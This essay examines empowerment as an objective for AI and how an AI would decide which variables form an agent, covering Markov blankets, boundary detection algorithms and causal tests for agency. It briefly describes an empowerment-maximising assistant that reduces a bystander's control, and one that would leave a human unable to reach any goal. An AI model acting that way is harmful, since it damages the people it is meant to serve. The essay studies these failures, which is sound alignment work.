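# How an AI's choice of agent boundaries changes whose control it counts and increases

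## Why control cannot be measured until an agent has been picked out

Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence what happens later. *Empowerment* (2005), by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, introduced it as an all-purpose drive for animals and machines, roughly a formal version of keeping one's options open. Researchers in AI safety have since proposed an AI whose goal is to increase the control that humans have over their own future. This is attractive because such an AI would not have to learn what each person wants. Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) makes the boldest version of the case. It argues that health, wealth, knowledge and influence help with nearly any goal, so an AI that supplies them will serve people whose values it has never modelled in detail.

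Cannell describes an experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques in which an assistant in a grid world tried to increase the number of places that another agent, the leader, could reach. Without knowing anything about the leader's reward, the assistant opened a door for it and, in a maze, got out of its way. With a short planning horizon the assistant did worse, and blocked the leader's path to keep it out of a tunnel with few options. The program already contained the leader as a separate agent, so nobody had to find it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) also starts its mathematics with the agents already separated, as one robot and one human, each with its own symbol and set of actions.

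An AI working in an office has no such symbol. It has a *world model*, an internal description of the variables in the world and how they affect one another, such as the position of a hand, the balance of an account, or the temperature of a room. None of these variables is labeled "person". If designers tell this AI to increase people's control, it must first decide which variables belong to an agent and which belong to the agent's environment. The line between them is the *agent boundary*.

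### Empowerment in bits

Klyubin and colleagues treated acting on the world as a way of sending a message. The agent chooses a sequence of actions, A. Some steps later the world is in a state S, and the workings of the world fix the probability p(s|a) of each state after each sequence. The question is how much S reveals about A. Information theory has a standard quantity for this, mutual information:

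I(A; S) = sum over a and s of p(a) p(s|a) log2 [ p(s|a) / p(s) ]

Its value depends on p(a), which is how often the agent picks each sequence. Empowerment is the largest value that any choice of p(a) can produce:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

The result comes in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Suppose a lamp has four buttons, each of which reliably produces its own colour. If the agent presses all four equally often, every colour has probability 1/4 and identifies the button that produced it, so the colour carries log2 4 = 2 bits. If the agent pressed one button half the time and split the rest evenly among the other three, the colour would carry only 1.79 bits, because an observer could often guess the button without looking. Empowerment is the maximum over all the ways the agent could divide its presses, so for this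 lamp it is 2 bits. For a lamp with eight buttons and eight reliable colours, it is 3 bits. In general, k outcomes that the agent can choose reliably give log2 k bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of outcomes.

An agent's control depends as much on how reliably its actions produce outcomes as on the number of possible outcomes. A switch that does what the agent wants nine times in ten, and the opposite otherwise, has two outcomes but gives only about 0.53 bits of control. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* that an agent with a hundred different actions that all end the same way has no control.

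*Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) stresses that empowerment measures only an agent's potential influence, not what the agent will actually do. A person who sits still all evening can have as many bits of empowerment as someone who keeps moving. The paper also stresses that the action distribution p(a) that attains the maximum differs from the behaviour of an agent that seeks empowerment.

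### What the formula takes as given

Computing the maximum requires first specifying whose actions A represents, which later states S includes, and what everyone else does in the meantime.

A mistake about whose actions count can produce a positive measurement of control where there is none. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) asks which parts of a physical scene make up the thrower, which the stone and which the outside world. It includes a simulated world in which one variable follows a fixed schedule. Treating the schedule as part of the environment correctly gives 0 bits of control, but treating it as the agent's action gives 1 bit, because the maximisation then runs over settings that nobody chooses.

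Even when everybody agrees on who the agent is, its measured control depends on which actions are counted as available. In one of the 2005 experiments, Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent twenty cells from a signal source, with a sensor that could register sixteen readings. With moves of at most four cells in each direction, the best set of moves their search found gave 2.81 bits over four steps. Allowing longer jumps raised the figure to 4 bits, the most that sixteen readings can carry. That agent really could do more with longer jumps. Cannell gives a case where the extra actions can't be used in practice. Some string of characters, typed today, would give any of us billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but nobody can work out what it is. A calculation that includes every possible string still counts the money as within reach.

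Whether two actions lead to different later states depends on what S includes. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right if S includes the sight and feel of the moving hand, but not if S is only the page that lies open at the end. They chose to count what the agent's own sensors register. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, it adds nothing to the patient's score, even if a neurosurgeon notices it.

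Their companion paper calculates how this choice affects empowerment. An agent on an open grid can reach 61 cells in five moves, which gives it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. The paper then adds a box that the agent can push. If the agent's sensor registers the box, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now end in the same cell with the box in different places. If the sensor registers only the agent's own position, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere on the grid, even though the agent can push the box just as well.

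Many later authors count states of the world instead of sensor readings. Cannell prefers this because an agent that wants control over its own sensors can get a great deal of it from a mirror. Counting world states also suits an AI that has to assess people's control without access to what they perceive. However, someone then has to specify which states matter.

That leaves everyone else. Nearly all of what a person can bring about depends on how other people and machines respond, so the calculation needs an assumption about their conduct, the *background behaviour*. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues handle it by averaging. If the robot takes action r with probability π(r|s) in state s, then the human's action h leads to the next state s′ with probability

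p(s′|s, h) = sum over r of π(r|s) P(s′|s, h, r)

and the human's empowerment is the capacity of this averaged channel. One of their examples shows how much rides on π. A human has three steps, four possible goals, and a board of seven toggles that have nothing to do with any of the goals. If the robot lets the toggles respond and blocks the goals, the human has eight options at each step, hence 512 distinguishable histories and 9 bits. If the robot freezes the toggles and lets the goals respond, there are 13 histories and about 3.7 bits. The human is the same in both versions and so are the rules of the world. An AI that maximised empowerment would pick the toggles, under which the human can attain none of the four goals, so a correct count of bits is still some way from a count of what people care about.

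### One person, with and without a phone

Moving the boundary changes all three choices. Suppose Ana is at home in the evening, and the later state is the condition of her flat a minute from now. She can switch the lamp on or off and raise or lower the blind. An app on her phone controls the heating, and the app runs on a timer that her flatmate set and locked.

If the agent's boundary is Ana's skin, the phone is part of her environment and its timer is background behaviour. She can bring about four states of the flat, so her empowerment is 2 bits.

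If the AI instead draws the boundary around Ana and the phone together, the signal from the phone to the boiler starts inside the agent. It therefore counts as one of the agent's actions, and the maximisation runs over it just as it does over the lamp and the blind. With the heating on or off, the four earlier states become eight, or 3 bits. This raises the *counted control*, the total that the AI computes from the agents it has chosen, even though nothing in the flat has changed and Ana still cannot turn on the heating.

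The two boundaries give different results in this example because the phone does something by itself. If Ana could set the heating by tapping the screen, her taps would reach the boiler whether or not the boundary included the phone, and both boundaries would give 3 bits. The difference would be larger for a phone whose AI assistant sends messages and spends money on its own initiative, because all of that counts as the human's control under the larger boundary.

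Moving the boundary outwards can also reduce the number of bits counted. Suppose the AI counts only states outside the agent, and Ana can leave her phone showing either a map or a message. That choice counts as one bit of control if the boundary is at her skin, but as none if the phone is part of the agent, because the screen is then no longer outside.

Which of the two boundaries is better depends on the case. The one at the skin is clearly better for the heating, but someone who keeps her diary, her contacts and much of her memory in a phone has a fair claim to the larger one. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and that whether a system counts as an agent at all depends on which boundary the observer adopts, along with the observer's standards for causing an action, pursuing a goal and adapting. Researchers who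 build their own agents can postpone choosing a boundary. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), a study of simulated creatures, uses "agent" to mean a predefined set of nodes and leaves how to find that set within a larger network for future work.

The mathematics is also the same for both sides of the line. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) proves that an agent's plasticity, roughly how far its environment can shape it, is identical to the environment's empowerment. The same calculation can measure Ana's control over the flat or the flat's control over her.

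### Would an AI draw the line where people do?

In an online discussion of brain-like AI, Cannell and a critic debated whether an AI would see people as people do. The critic argued that human actions and human values are one way of modelling the world among many. An AI could represent a human body as a mechanism that keeps its oxygen and vitamins in balance, or as atoms obeying the laws of physics. It could represent society as a growing organism that follows a few differential equations, or treat humans together with their clothes and phones as the agents. Anyone who questions the AI about human values might therefore get answers about the wrong thing. Empowerment has the same weakness, though less obviously, because it depends on which part of the world the AI takes to be the agent and which actions the AI thinks that agent has.

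Cannell replied that, unlike the critic, he was talking about a future AI that would be roughly a virtual brain, with a language model that people can question as only one part of it. He said the critic's alternatives were linguistic abstractions that have little to do with how a brain models other agents, and that empathy and altruism are much older than those concepts. A successful brain-like AI, he said, would locate people the way brains do.

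This partly persuaded the critic, who agreed that evolution reliably gives animals a sense of other minds, and that an AI raised in something like our ancestral environment might well draw the line around humans roughly where we do. The critic still denied that the alternatives need language, arguing that using a model feels like perceiving the world. Someone who says that birds fly south to avoid winter has applied a human model to the birds without noticing. A different environment, or a training algorithm that relies more on memorisation than evolution did, could produce a different sense of other minds. But the critic granted that different minds are more likely to share the idea of empowering an agent than to share human values, and no longer considered the AI's failure to find that idea the main worry. Cannell took this as near agreement, and added his own worry that an AI that empowers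 people might keep them alive and wealthy but care too little about their suffering.

The concession is reasonable, but it assumes the AI is brain-like. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a later forum post, raises a doubt that applies even then. People think of a choice as starting with the person who makes it. The better an AI can predict someone, the more it will see that person's choices, and even their deepest desires, as effects of biology and circumstance. Klyubin and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming in their formula that the agent has "free will," meaning its actions have no causes inside the model. An AI that has found causes for everything has to decide where to stop tracing them and treat something as an agent's action.

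Even if Cannell is right about brains, Ana's phone remains a problem, because people disagree about it. Elsewhere he named the choice of agents as one of two major difficulties for the whole plan, and said that the right ones are clearly not just individual human brains. People are partly altruistic, so an AI that increases the options of a single brain gets even that person's long-term interests wrong. He suggested empowering humanity, or agency more broadly. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* calls agency "a fluid hierarchical concept". The two halves of a brain normally work as one agent but can act as separate agents in split-brain patients, and organisations and corporations are agents too.

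The choice of whose control to count also affects whoever is left out. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which an assistant that maximised one human's empowerment reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27 to 56% of the test environments.

An AI can get agent boundaries in three ways. It can search the statistics of its world model for a Markov blanket (a set of variables that screens off an inside from an outside), change things and watch which variables adapt, or take a list from its designers. It must also choose its *units*, meaning what it counts as one agent when it adds up control. A *partition* assigns each person in the world model to exactly one unit, so a company of six could count as six persons, two teams of three, or one firm.

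## Finding boundaries with Markov blankets

Suppose the office AI has a year of records in several thousand unlabelled columns of numbers and must work out which columns belong to the same person.

To find agent boundaries, the AI can use the fact that the inside of a person interacts with the rest of the world through a fairly small number of channels. Colleagues can tell what Ana is thinking only from what she says, writes and does, and the weather affects her thoughts only through her senses. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables through which all such influence between an inside and an outside passes. If the AI finds one, it has a candidate for an agent boundary.

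### The four parts of a blanket

A blanket sorts the variables in a world model into four kinds. *Internal* variables lie inside the agent, like Ana's memories and plans. *Sensory* variables carry influence inwards, as her eyes and ears do, and *active* variables carry it outwards, as her hands and voice do. Everything else is *external*. The sensory and active variables together make up the blanket. Write z for the internal variables, b for the blanket and e for the external variables. Then b is a Markov blanket if

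p(z, e | b) = p(z | b) p(e | b)

Once you know b, you can learn nothing more about z from e. For example, people usually think of umbrellas more often when it rains. But if you already knew everything Ana was seeing, hearing and doing, learning that it was raining would not help you guess what she was thinking.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as part of a method for reasoning with probabilities. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a house alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement, movement or a power surge can set off the alarm, and the neighbours phone if they hear it. The blanket of "movement" is the burglar, the cat,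 the alarm and the power surge. The phone calls fall outside it, because someone who already knows whether the alarm rang learns nothing more about movement from a neighbour's call. The surge is in the blanket, even though it neither causes movement nor results from it, because if the alarm rang without a surge, something probably moved.

People and their surroundings change from moment to moment, so a useful blanket has to hold over time. *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, by Andrew Critch, measures how far a real boundary falls short of this in each direction. The inward leak, which Critch calls infiltration, is the information that the external state now gives about the agent's next internal and active states, over and above what the agent's own present state already gives:

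infiltration = I(next internal, next active ; external now | internal, active and sensory now)

The outward leak, exfiltration, is the information that the present internal state gives about the next sensory and external states to someone who already knows the present sensory, active and external states. Both leaks are zero for a perfect blanket, but no living thing has one. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a shorter account of Critch's proposal, gives as examples viruses, which get into people in ways people can't control, and brain waves, which spread into the fields around the head.

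### How much leakage to allow

An AI that insisted on zero leakage would therefore find no people at all, and has to work with a tolerance. It proposes clusters of variables that tend to vary together. For each cluster it picks out the variables that seem to form the blanket, and computes how much information the inside and the outside still share once the blanket is known:

I(Z; E | B) = sum over z, e and b of p(z, e, b) log2 [ p(z, e | b) / ( p(z | b) p(e | b) ) ]

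This leftover is zero exactly when the blanket condition holds. The AI accepts the cluster as a possible agent if the leftover is below the tolerance. Otherwise, it tries other clusters, usually by merging existing ones.

The tolerance can determine how many people the AI finds. Take two workers who never speak to each other. Each morning a shared calendar shows either "office" or "home", with equal probability. Each worker follows it, but misreads it one day in ten, independently of the other. The AI's model contains the two workers' actions but not the calendar. The workers do the same thing when both read correctly, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or when both misread, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. So they agree on 82% of days and differ on 18%. Their actions share

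I = 1 − H(0.18) ≈ 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits

where H(0.18) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a yes-or-no event that has an 18% chance of happening.

With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the leftover is too large, so the AI merges the two workers into one agent. With a tolerance of 0.5 bits, it counts them as two agents. The workers are the same in both cases, and neither influences the other.

When the model includes the calendar, the leftover drops to zero, because only the workers' misreadings remain to be predicted and those are independent. The workers then separate at any tolerance. In a finite record, the estimate would come out slightly above zero by chance, so a real program would still need a small allowance. If the AI itself misreads the calendar one day in ten, the leftover is about 0.09 bits, so the workers count as two people at a tolerance of 0.1 but merge at 0.05.

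Office workers share many causes like this calendar, such as deadlines, school holidays and emails to all staff, and no model will include every one. Raising the tolerance is a poor substitute for including the missing variables. A tolerance of 0.5 bits separates the two workers, but it would also separate one person's left hand from the right if the hands matched 82% of the time.

### What a search program found

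A program for unsupervised agent discovery, released in December 2025, does this kind of search on unlabelled data. It first drops variables that rarely change. It then groups the rest into clusters by how much information they share, and tests each cluster for the blanket condition up to a tolerance. If the tests fail, it lowers the number of clusters and starts again. Finally, it sorts the variables of each accepted cluster into sensory, active and internal, and treats everything else as external to that cluster. Its developer tried it on simulated agents, which were simple machines with a few states each in a shared environment. It does not yet find agents in real-world data.

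When the simulated agents shared resources or interacted in other ways, the program quickly joined them into one. This is correct under a strict blanket condition, since agents that affect each other are not independent. But it would be a bad way to count people, because the AI would find fewer of them the more closely they worked together. Six colleagues who share a budget and answer each other's emails could be counted as a single agent. If one of them then took over the whole budget, the change would happen inside that unit, and an AI that adds up the control of units could miss it.

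The program also counted agents as one if they did exactly the same thing. Its developer gives the example of solar panels in different places that all respond to the sun in the same way. The program groups them into one cluster, and the blanket test confirms the result. Adding the sun to the data may not help the way adding the calendar did, because the program groups variables by the information they share before it accounts for any common cause. The blanket test can't undo the grouping either, because if each panel has a blanket, those blankets together surround the whole set and the merged cluster passes. The test can show that a cluster leaves out something that belongs inside, but it can't show that a cluster is too large.

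Six cashiers who follow the same script at the same hours would likewise count as one person, though any of them could walk out alone. Empowerment depends on options like this one, which don't appear in the record unless someone takes them.

Rare actions cause a related problem. The program tended to misclassify variables that seldom changed, so the developer rewrote the simulated agents to have none. This problem matters a good deal for people, because much of our control over the future consists of being able to do things that most of us do only a few times in our lives, such as resigning, calling an ambulance or signing a contract. A record of an ordinary year might not show that Ana can do any of these.

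The developer names further difficulties, including overlooked common causes, which can put a boundary in the wrong place, as the calendar did. An AI system might never show up as one agent because it runs on several computers and depends on human operators. And if an agent learns and changes its behaviour while the program is collecting data, the samples from before and after the change describe different behaviour.

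### The grasshopper

All of this assumes that the same variables describe the agent over time. An office record might have one column that gives the position of Ana's right hand all year. A camera instead records the brightness of fixed points in a room, so the variables that describe Ana change as she walks around.

Abram Demski, a researcher in the theory of agents, published an argument by his colleague Sam Eisenstat that blankets cannot mark the boundaries of anything that moves as agents do. Suppose an AI's model has one variable for each small patch of a meadow at each moment. While a grasshopper in the meadow sits still, the AI can draw a blanket around the patches it occupies. If the grasshopper always hops left at noon, the AI can still draw one by including the patches it will occupy at each moment. But a real grasshopper hops left or right depending on what it sees. A blanket is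 a fixed set of variables that has to work for every possible outcome, so this one would have to include both landing places, and would then contain a lot of grass. The AI can't solve this by waiting to see which way the grasshopper goes, because the blanket is defined by the model's probabilities before anyone looks. The AI could use variables that travel with the animal, such as "temperature of the left hind leg", but defining them requires having already found the grasshopper, which is what the blanket was supposed to do.

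John Wentworth, who works on similar questions, replied that this argument is too narrow because it considers only blankets made of variables already in the diagram. The definition requires only that the inside and the outside be independent given *some* quantities, and those quantities can be complicated functions of the variables. "The temperature at the grasshopper's surface, wherever that is" depends on every patch in the meadow, but it is still well defined and can be part of a blanket.

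Demski later accepted this. His post now has a note that he no longer endorses it, and *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* dropped its summary of his criticism. The retraction seems right to me on whether blankets exist for moving agents, the only question it covers.

It leaves open how an AI would find the right quantities. An AI could combine the patches of a meadow in endlessly many ways, and Wentworth said he had no full answer for how to point at something that moves.

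Demski also guessed that a blanket loses the direction of influence when it no longer consists of variables in a causal diagram. In a diagram, the arrows distinguish what the agent does from what happens to it, but a quantity computed from the whole meadow has no arrows. An AI that measures control needs them to know which parts of the boundary are actions. Someone else in the discussion suggested building a second, coarser causal model on top of the first, so that a change in the coarse model corresponds to a definite change in the fine one.

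Identifying the same agent over time is a separate problem. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) points out that most methods identify structures at each moment and then match them from one moment to the next. This usually works, but can fail when similar structures collide or overlap, as when two people pass in a crowded doorway. Biehl instead looks for patterns that extend through both space and time, in which every part makes every other part more probable. This removes the need for matching, but Biehl calls the computation infeasible for large systems without major approximations. The method also picks out things that aren't agents, such as soap bubbles.

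### Boundaries that move with the agent

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that lets the boundary move. At every moment, the algorithm labels each small element of the scene as part of the environment, the boundary or the inside of an object. An element's label can change over time, but not directly from inside to environment. The algorithm also keeps a few large-scale variables that summarise what each of these three parts is doing. The equations allow the inside and the environment to affect each other only through the boundary. The algorithm estimates the labels, finds the large-scale variables that fit them best, uses those to improve the labels, and repeats.

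The algorithm's clearest success is with a burning fuse. It receives the temperature, fuel and oxygen supply at 200 points along the fuse and labels the flame as a moving object, even though the material in the flame constantly changes. In one run the flame goes out, and the algorithm stops labeling it as an object at about the same time. This result answers critics who had used flames as a counterexample to defining things by their Markov blankets.

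Beck and Ramstead note that every element has a blanket at every moment, simply because of how it connects to its neighbours, so having a blanket can't be what makes something an object. Letting the boundary move makes this problem worse, because it adds a huge number of candidates. To choose among them, Beck and Ramstead use a separate principle, simplicity, and prefer the labels that give the whole system its most compact description.

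Even so, the algorithm does not always give a single answer. Newton's cradle is the desk toy in which five balls hang in a row, and a ball that swings in at one end knocks out a ball at the other. In the most common solution, the moving ball is the object whichever side it is on, and the still balls are the environment. In the second most common, the still balls are the boundary, the ball that flies out on one side is the object, and the one on the other side is the environment. Both solutions are sensible. With the fuse, the algorithm sometimes labeled the burnt part behind the flame as the object, though it scored that solution lower.

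Simplicity is a reasonable guide for predicting a system, but a doubtful one for deciding whose control counts. If the staff of a call centre all follow one procedure, the most compact description of the call centre may well contain only one object. Beck and Ramstead also sort objects into types by how their boundaries behave, regardless of what happens inside. By that standard, a person who answers customers by text and a program that sends the same replies are the same type of object, and an AI meant to increase human control would need another way to tell them apart.

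According to the paper, the present version divides systems up sensibly but is not reliable for prediction, because it treats the large-scale dynamics as linear and lets the labels drift when no data come in. This also limits its practical use, since an AI computing control has to predict what would follow from actions that nobody has taken yet.

### A flock with its own blanket

If the search works perfectly and finds a blanket around every person in the office, it may also find one around each team and another around the firm. *What the flock knows that the birds do not* (Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo, 2025) gives a simple model of how this can happen.

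In one simulation, 100 birds move on a grid, each heading in one of four directions. Every bird is an agent with its own blanket. It observes the headings of its eight neighbours, infers which way to go, and turns. Within a few steps many of the birds line up, and a second blanket appears around the group. Some birds now form the internal part of the flock. Others, nearer its edge in terms of who flies with whom, form its sensory and active parts, and the remaining birds belong to its environment. The birds' blankets are nested within the flock's, and the birds remain agents while the flock is also an agent.

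The flock also carries information that its members individually lack. In a second experiment, a predator appeared at a random place, once early on and again after a large flock had formed. Maisto and colleagues measured how much the states of two birds revealed about which quarter of the grid the predator was in. Individual birds revealed nothing measurable, but pairs carried information about the second predator, even when the two birds were five cells apart. This is some reason to take groups seriously as units, because an AI that examined the birds one by one would miss that information. However, the result concerns what the flock registers, not what it can bring about. The birds were programmed to scatter at random in response to the predator.

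The model's method for finding the flock's blanket gives less support to the idea that the flock has one definite edge. The authors choose a stretch of time and link any two birds that flew the same way during it, more strongly the more often they did so. A standard calculation then places every bird on a line, with one loosely connected community towards each end. The birds near the middle become the blanket, and the cutoff is typically set so that they make up 10 to 20% of the total. The procedure never tests whether the inside and the outside are independent given the blanket. It also doesn't determine which community is the flock and which is its environment, because the authors pick one as the reference.

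An AI that used this procedure on an office would get different groups depending on the period it analysed. Data from the week before a product launch might give one large cluster, while data from a full year might give the departments. Each person would have a blanket in either period. Persons, teams and the firm are therefore all valid levels under this method, and the AI has to choose among them because the conditional-independence formula does not favour any of them.

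### Is the blanket in the world or in the model?

Many people who use Markov blankets this way draw on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose free energy principle describes living things as systems that keep their sensations from becoming too surprising. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this literature conflates two ideas. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a model that helps a scientist see which variables can be ignored, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a physical boundary in the world, like a cell membrane. The mathematics supports Pearl blankets, but they argue that moving from these to Friston blankets requires further assumptions that nobody has properly defended.

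Bruineberg and colleagues' main example is Friston's 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup", in which particles drift through a fluid and form a blob. Friston recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically and took the eight most densely connected ones as the internal states. He then found their Markov blanket by tracing their causes, their effects and the other causes of those effects. When he coloured the particles by group, they looked like a cell inside a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues say such a ring is to be expected when particles affect only their near neighbours. They also ask why the record left out the mechanical forces, which were part of the simulation too. Friston also had to choose the internal states before he could find the blanket, and he would have found a different blanket if he had started with other particles.

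The same choices arise in an office. An AI could link people who email each other, share a budget or sit together, and it could start from any person.

A second example is the doctor's test in which a tap below the knee makes the leg kick. The spinal neurons that cause the kick respond both to the hammer and to commands from the patient's brain. If the brain's command is the internal state, its effect is the firing of the spinal neurons. The hammer also causes that firing, so it belongs to the blanket, just as the power surge did in the alarm example. The patient's boundary then includes the doctor's hammer. Treating the spinal neurons as the internal state instead doesn't solve the problem, because someone else could push the leg, and that push would then be part of the blanket. If an AI that measures control took the hammer for one of the patient's active variables, it would credit the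 patient with the doctor's choices, which is the same mistake as in the example of Ana's heating timer.

Bruineberg and colleagues add that where the blanket falls depends on how much detail the modeller includes. The hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the neurons, and a modeller could divide this chain further. Blankets therefore "cannot simply be ‘detected’ in some objective way".

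The journal published their article with more than thirty commentaries. One commentator accepted that blankets fail to supply a single principled boundary but denied that this counts against them. The commentator argued that a general theory of agents should not be expected to give just one boundary, and that the extra assumptions are neither arbitrary nor a reason to think that blankets are only useful fictions. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) welcomed the distinction between the two kinds of blanket but thought it too sharp, and proposed a continuum instead. Beck and Ramstead present their algorithm partly as an answer to the critics, but they concede much of the critics' point. They claim only that good labels help with prediction and compression, not that their labels have any metaphysical significance.

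The commentator's reply convincingly defends the theory. Ana can have one boundary at her skin and another that includes her phone, and both can be real. But the reply is less useful to an AI that has to add up control, because the two boundaries gave 2 bits and 3 bits for the same evening. Someone has to decide which figure the AI should act on, or have it compute both and check whether they lead to different actions.

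Another commentary, *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), traces the trouble to the difference between watching and intervening. To predict the results of its own actions, an agent needs a causal model of the world that includes its own boundary, and a blanket that can be drawn almost anywhere obscures this need. In the example of the two workers with the shared calendar, an AI that only watched their actions couldn't tell whether one copies the other or both follow something unseen, but it could find out by changing what one of them does.

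## Finding agents by changing the world and watching what adapts

The office AI could also experiment instead of only reading its records. A search for Markov blankets merges six cashiers who follow the same script at the same hours. But if the AI offered one of them double pay for evening shifts, that cashier might switch to evenings while the other five kept their usual hours. A similar offer would not change how solar panels follow the sun.

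In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this difference to define agents. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses what to do, if its actions affected the world differently. One of their examples is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm learned of it, the firm would probably charge a different price. Their contrasting example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as any plug an engineer could design, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

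The rock is a problem for definitions that consider only what a system actually does. Under an earlier proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, something is an agent if assuming that it pursues an objective gives a shorter description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this test could count the rock as an agent. They add that the test can't work for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because its behaviour is already too short to compress.

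Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether the process that created it is included. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues take the same view of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and reward, because the training process adapts but the finished policy usually does not.

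The timer that controls Ana's heating is a similar case. It would start the boiler at the same hour even if the boiler had begun to cool the flat, though the flatmate who set it would have chosen differently in that case. Either way, the heating doesn't respond to anything Ana wants, so an AI that used this test would have a reason not to count it among her actions.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues explain their procedure with the example of a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

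| Object-level variable | What it records on one run | Its mechanism variable |
|---|---|---|
| D | the direction the mouse chooses | the mouse's policy |
| X | the square where it ends up | the iciness, p |
| U | whether it gets the cheese | the cheese distribution, q |

*Object-level variables* record what happens on a single run. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which fixes how it depends on its direct causes. An experimenter can intervene on either kind. Carrying the mouse to the left square on one run is an object-level intervention, and the mouse can't prepare for it. Changing the ice for all runs is a mechanism intervention. The mouse can learn about this change and adopt a new policy, and this adaptation appears in the model as an arrow from one mechanism variable to another.

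A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese by ending up on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

chance of cheese after choosing right = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Choosing left gives only 0.30, so a mouse that knows the ice and the cheese chooses right.

Algorithm 1 finds the arrows by taking two variables at a time, holding all the others fixed, changing one of the two, and drawing an arrow if the other responds. If the experimenter lowers q from 0.9 to 0.1, the two chances swap and the mouse switches to left, so there is an arrow from the cheese distribution to the policy. If the experimenter instead leaves q at 0.9 and lowers p to 0.25, the mouse does best by choosing left and slipping right, so there is also an arrow from the iciness to the policy.

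The mouse wants the cheese for its own sake, but the ice matters to it only because of the cheese. To separate the two, Algorithm 1 marks some arrows as *terminal*. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it passes two tests:

1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has stopped W's direct effects from responding to W.
2. V's mechanism no longer responds once the experimenter has stopped V's direct effects from responding to V.

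The arrow from the iciness fails the first test, because the mouse would have no reason to adjust to the ice if a machine handed out cheese by coin toss, wherever the mouse was standing. The arrow from the cheese distribution passes, because getting the cheese has no further effects in the model to cut. It also passes the second test. If the mouse ended up left or right regardless of its choice, moving the cheese would not change its policy.

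Algorithm 2 uses the terminal arrows to identify the agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism. A variable is a *utility*, something that an agent wants for its own sake, if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. In this model, D is a decision, U is its utility and X is a chance variable, so there is one agent, the mouse.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms give the right answer under five assumptions, some of which are hard to meet when the agents are people. Agents must always do what is best for them, however the experimenter changes the world. They must never switch between equally good options for no reason, since that would look like adaptation. The experimenter must also be able to make any variable, including Ana's salary, depend on its causes in any way. Under weaker conditions the method still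 finds decisions, but may also report some that don't exist.

According to the paper, the method should recognise humans reliably, because people usually adapt once they know about a change, and an experimenter can tell them about it. They need to know because, if the AI altered Ana's bonus scheme without her noticing, she would work as before and look like the rock. Even after hearing about the change, someone who keeps promises regardless of the consequences might look like the rock too.

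Some people would fail the test. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, a post partly by the same researchers, don't use "agent" for a completely paralysed person, who has no way to choose an action. That restriction is sensible in a study of goal-directed behaviour, but an AI that used the test to decide which people to count would leave out someone who had more control to gain than almost anyone else.

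### Which decisions belong to the same agent?

Unlike the mouse, which makes one decision, Ana makes thousands. Algorithm 2 groups decisions by their utilities, assigning two decisions to the same agent if a chain of terminal arrows, followed in either direction, links them. In one of the paper's examples, a system makes two decisions in a row that serve a single utility, and a human can override each of them. The algorithm correctly assigns both decisions to one agent.

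The grouping also works for a common design in reinforcement learning, the *actor-critic* system. The critic predicts the reward for every possible action, and the actor uses those predictions to pick one. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the real reward. The actor's utility is the reward that the critic predicted for the chosen action. The critic's utility is minus the square of the difference between that prediction and the real reward, so it is higher when the prediction is more accurate.

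If an experimenter changes how the world responds to actions, the critic revises its predictions. The actor does not respond to the change as long as the critic's predictions stay fixed, because it follows only those predictions. Each part therefore has its own utility, no terminal arrow connects them, and the algorithm finds two agents.

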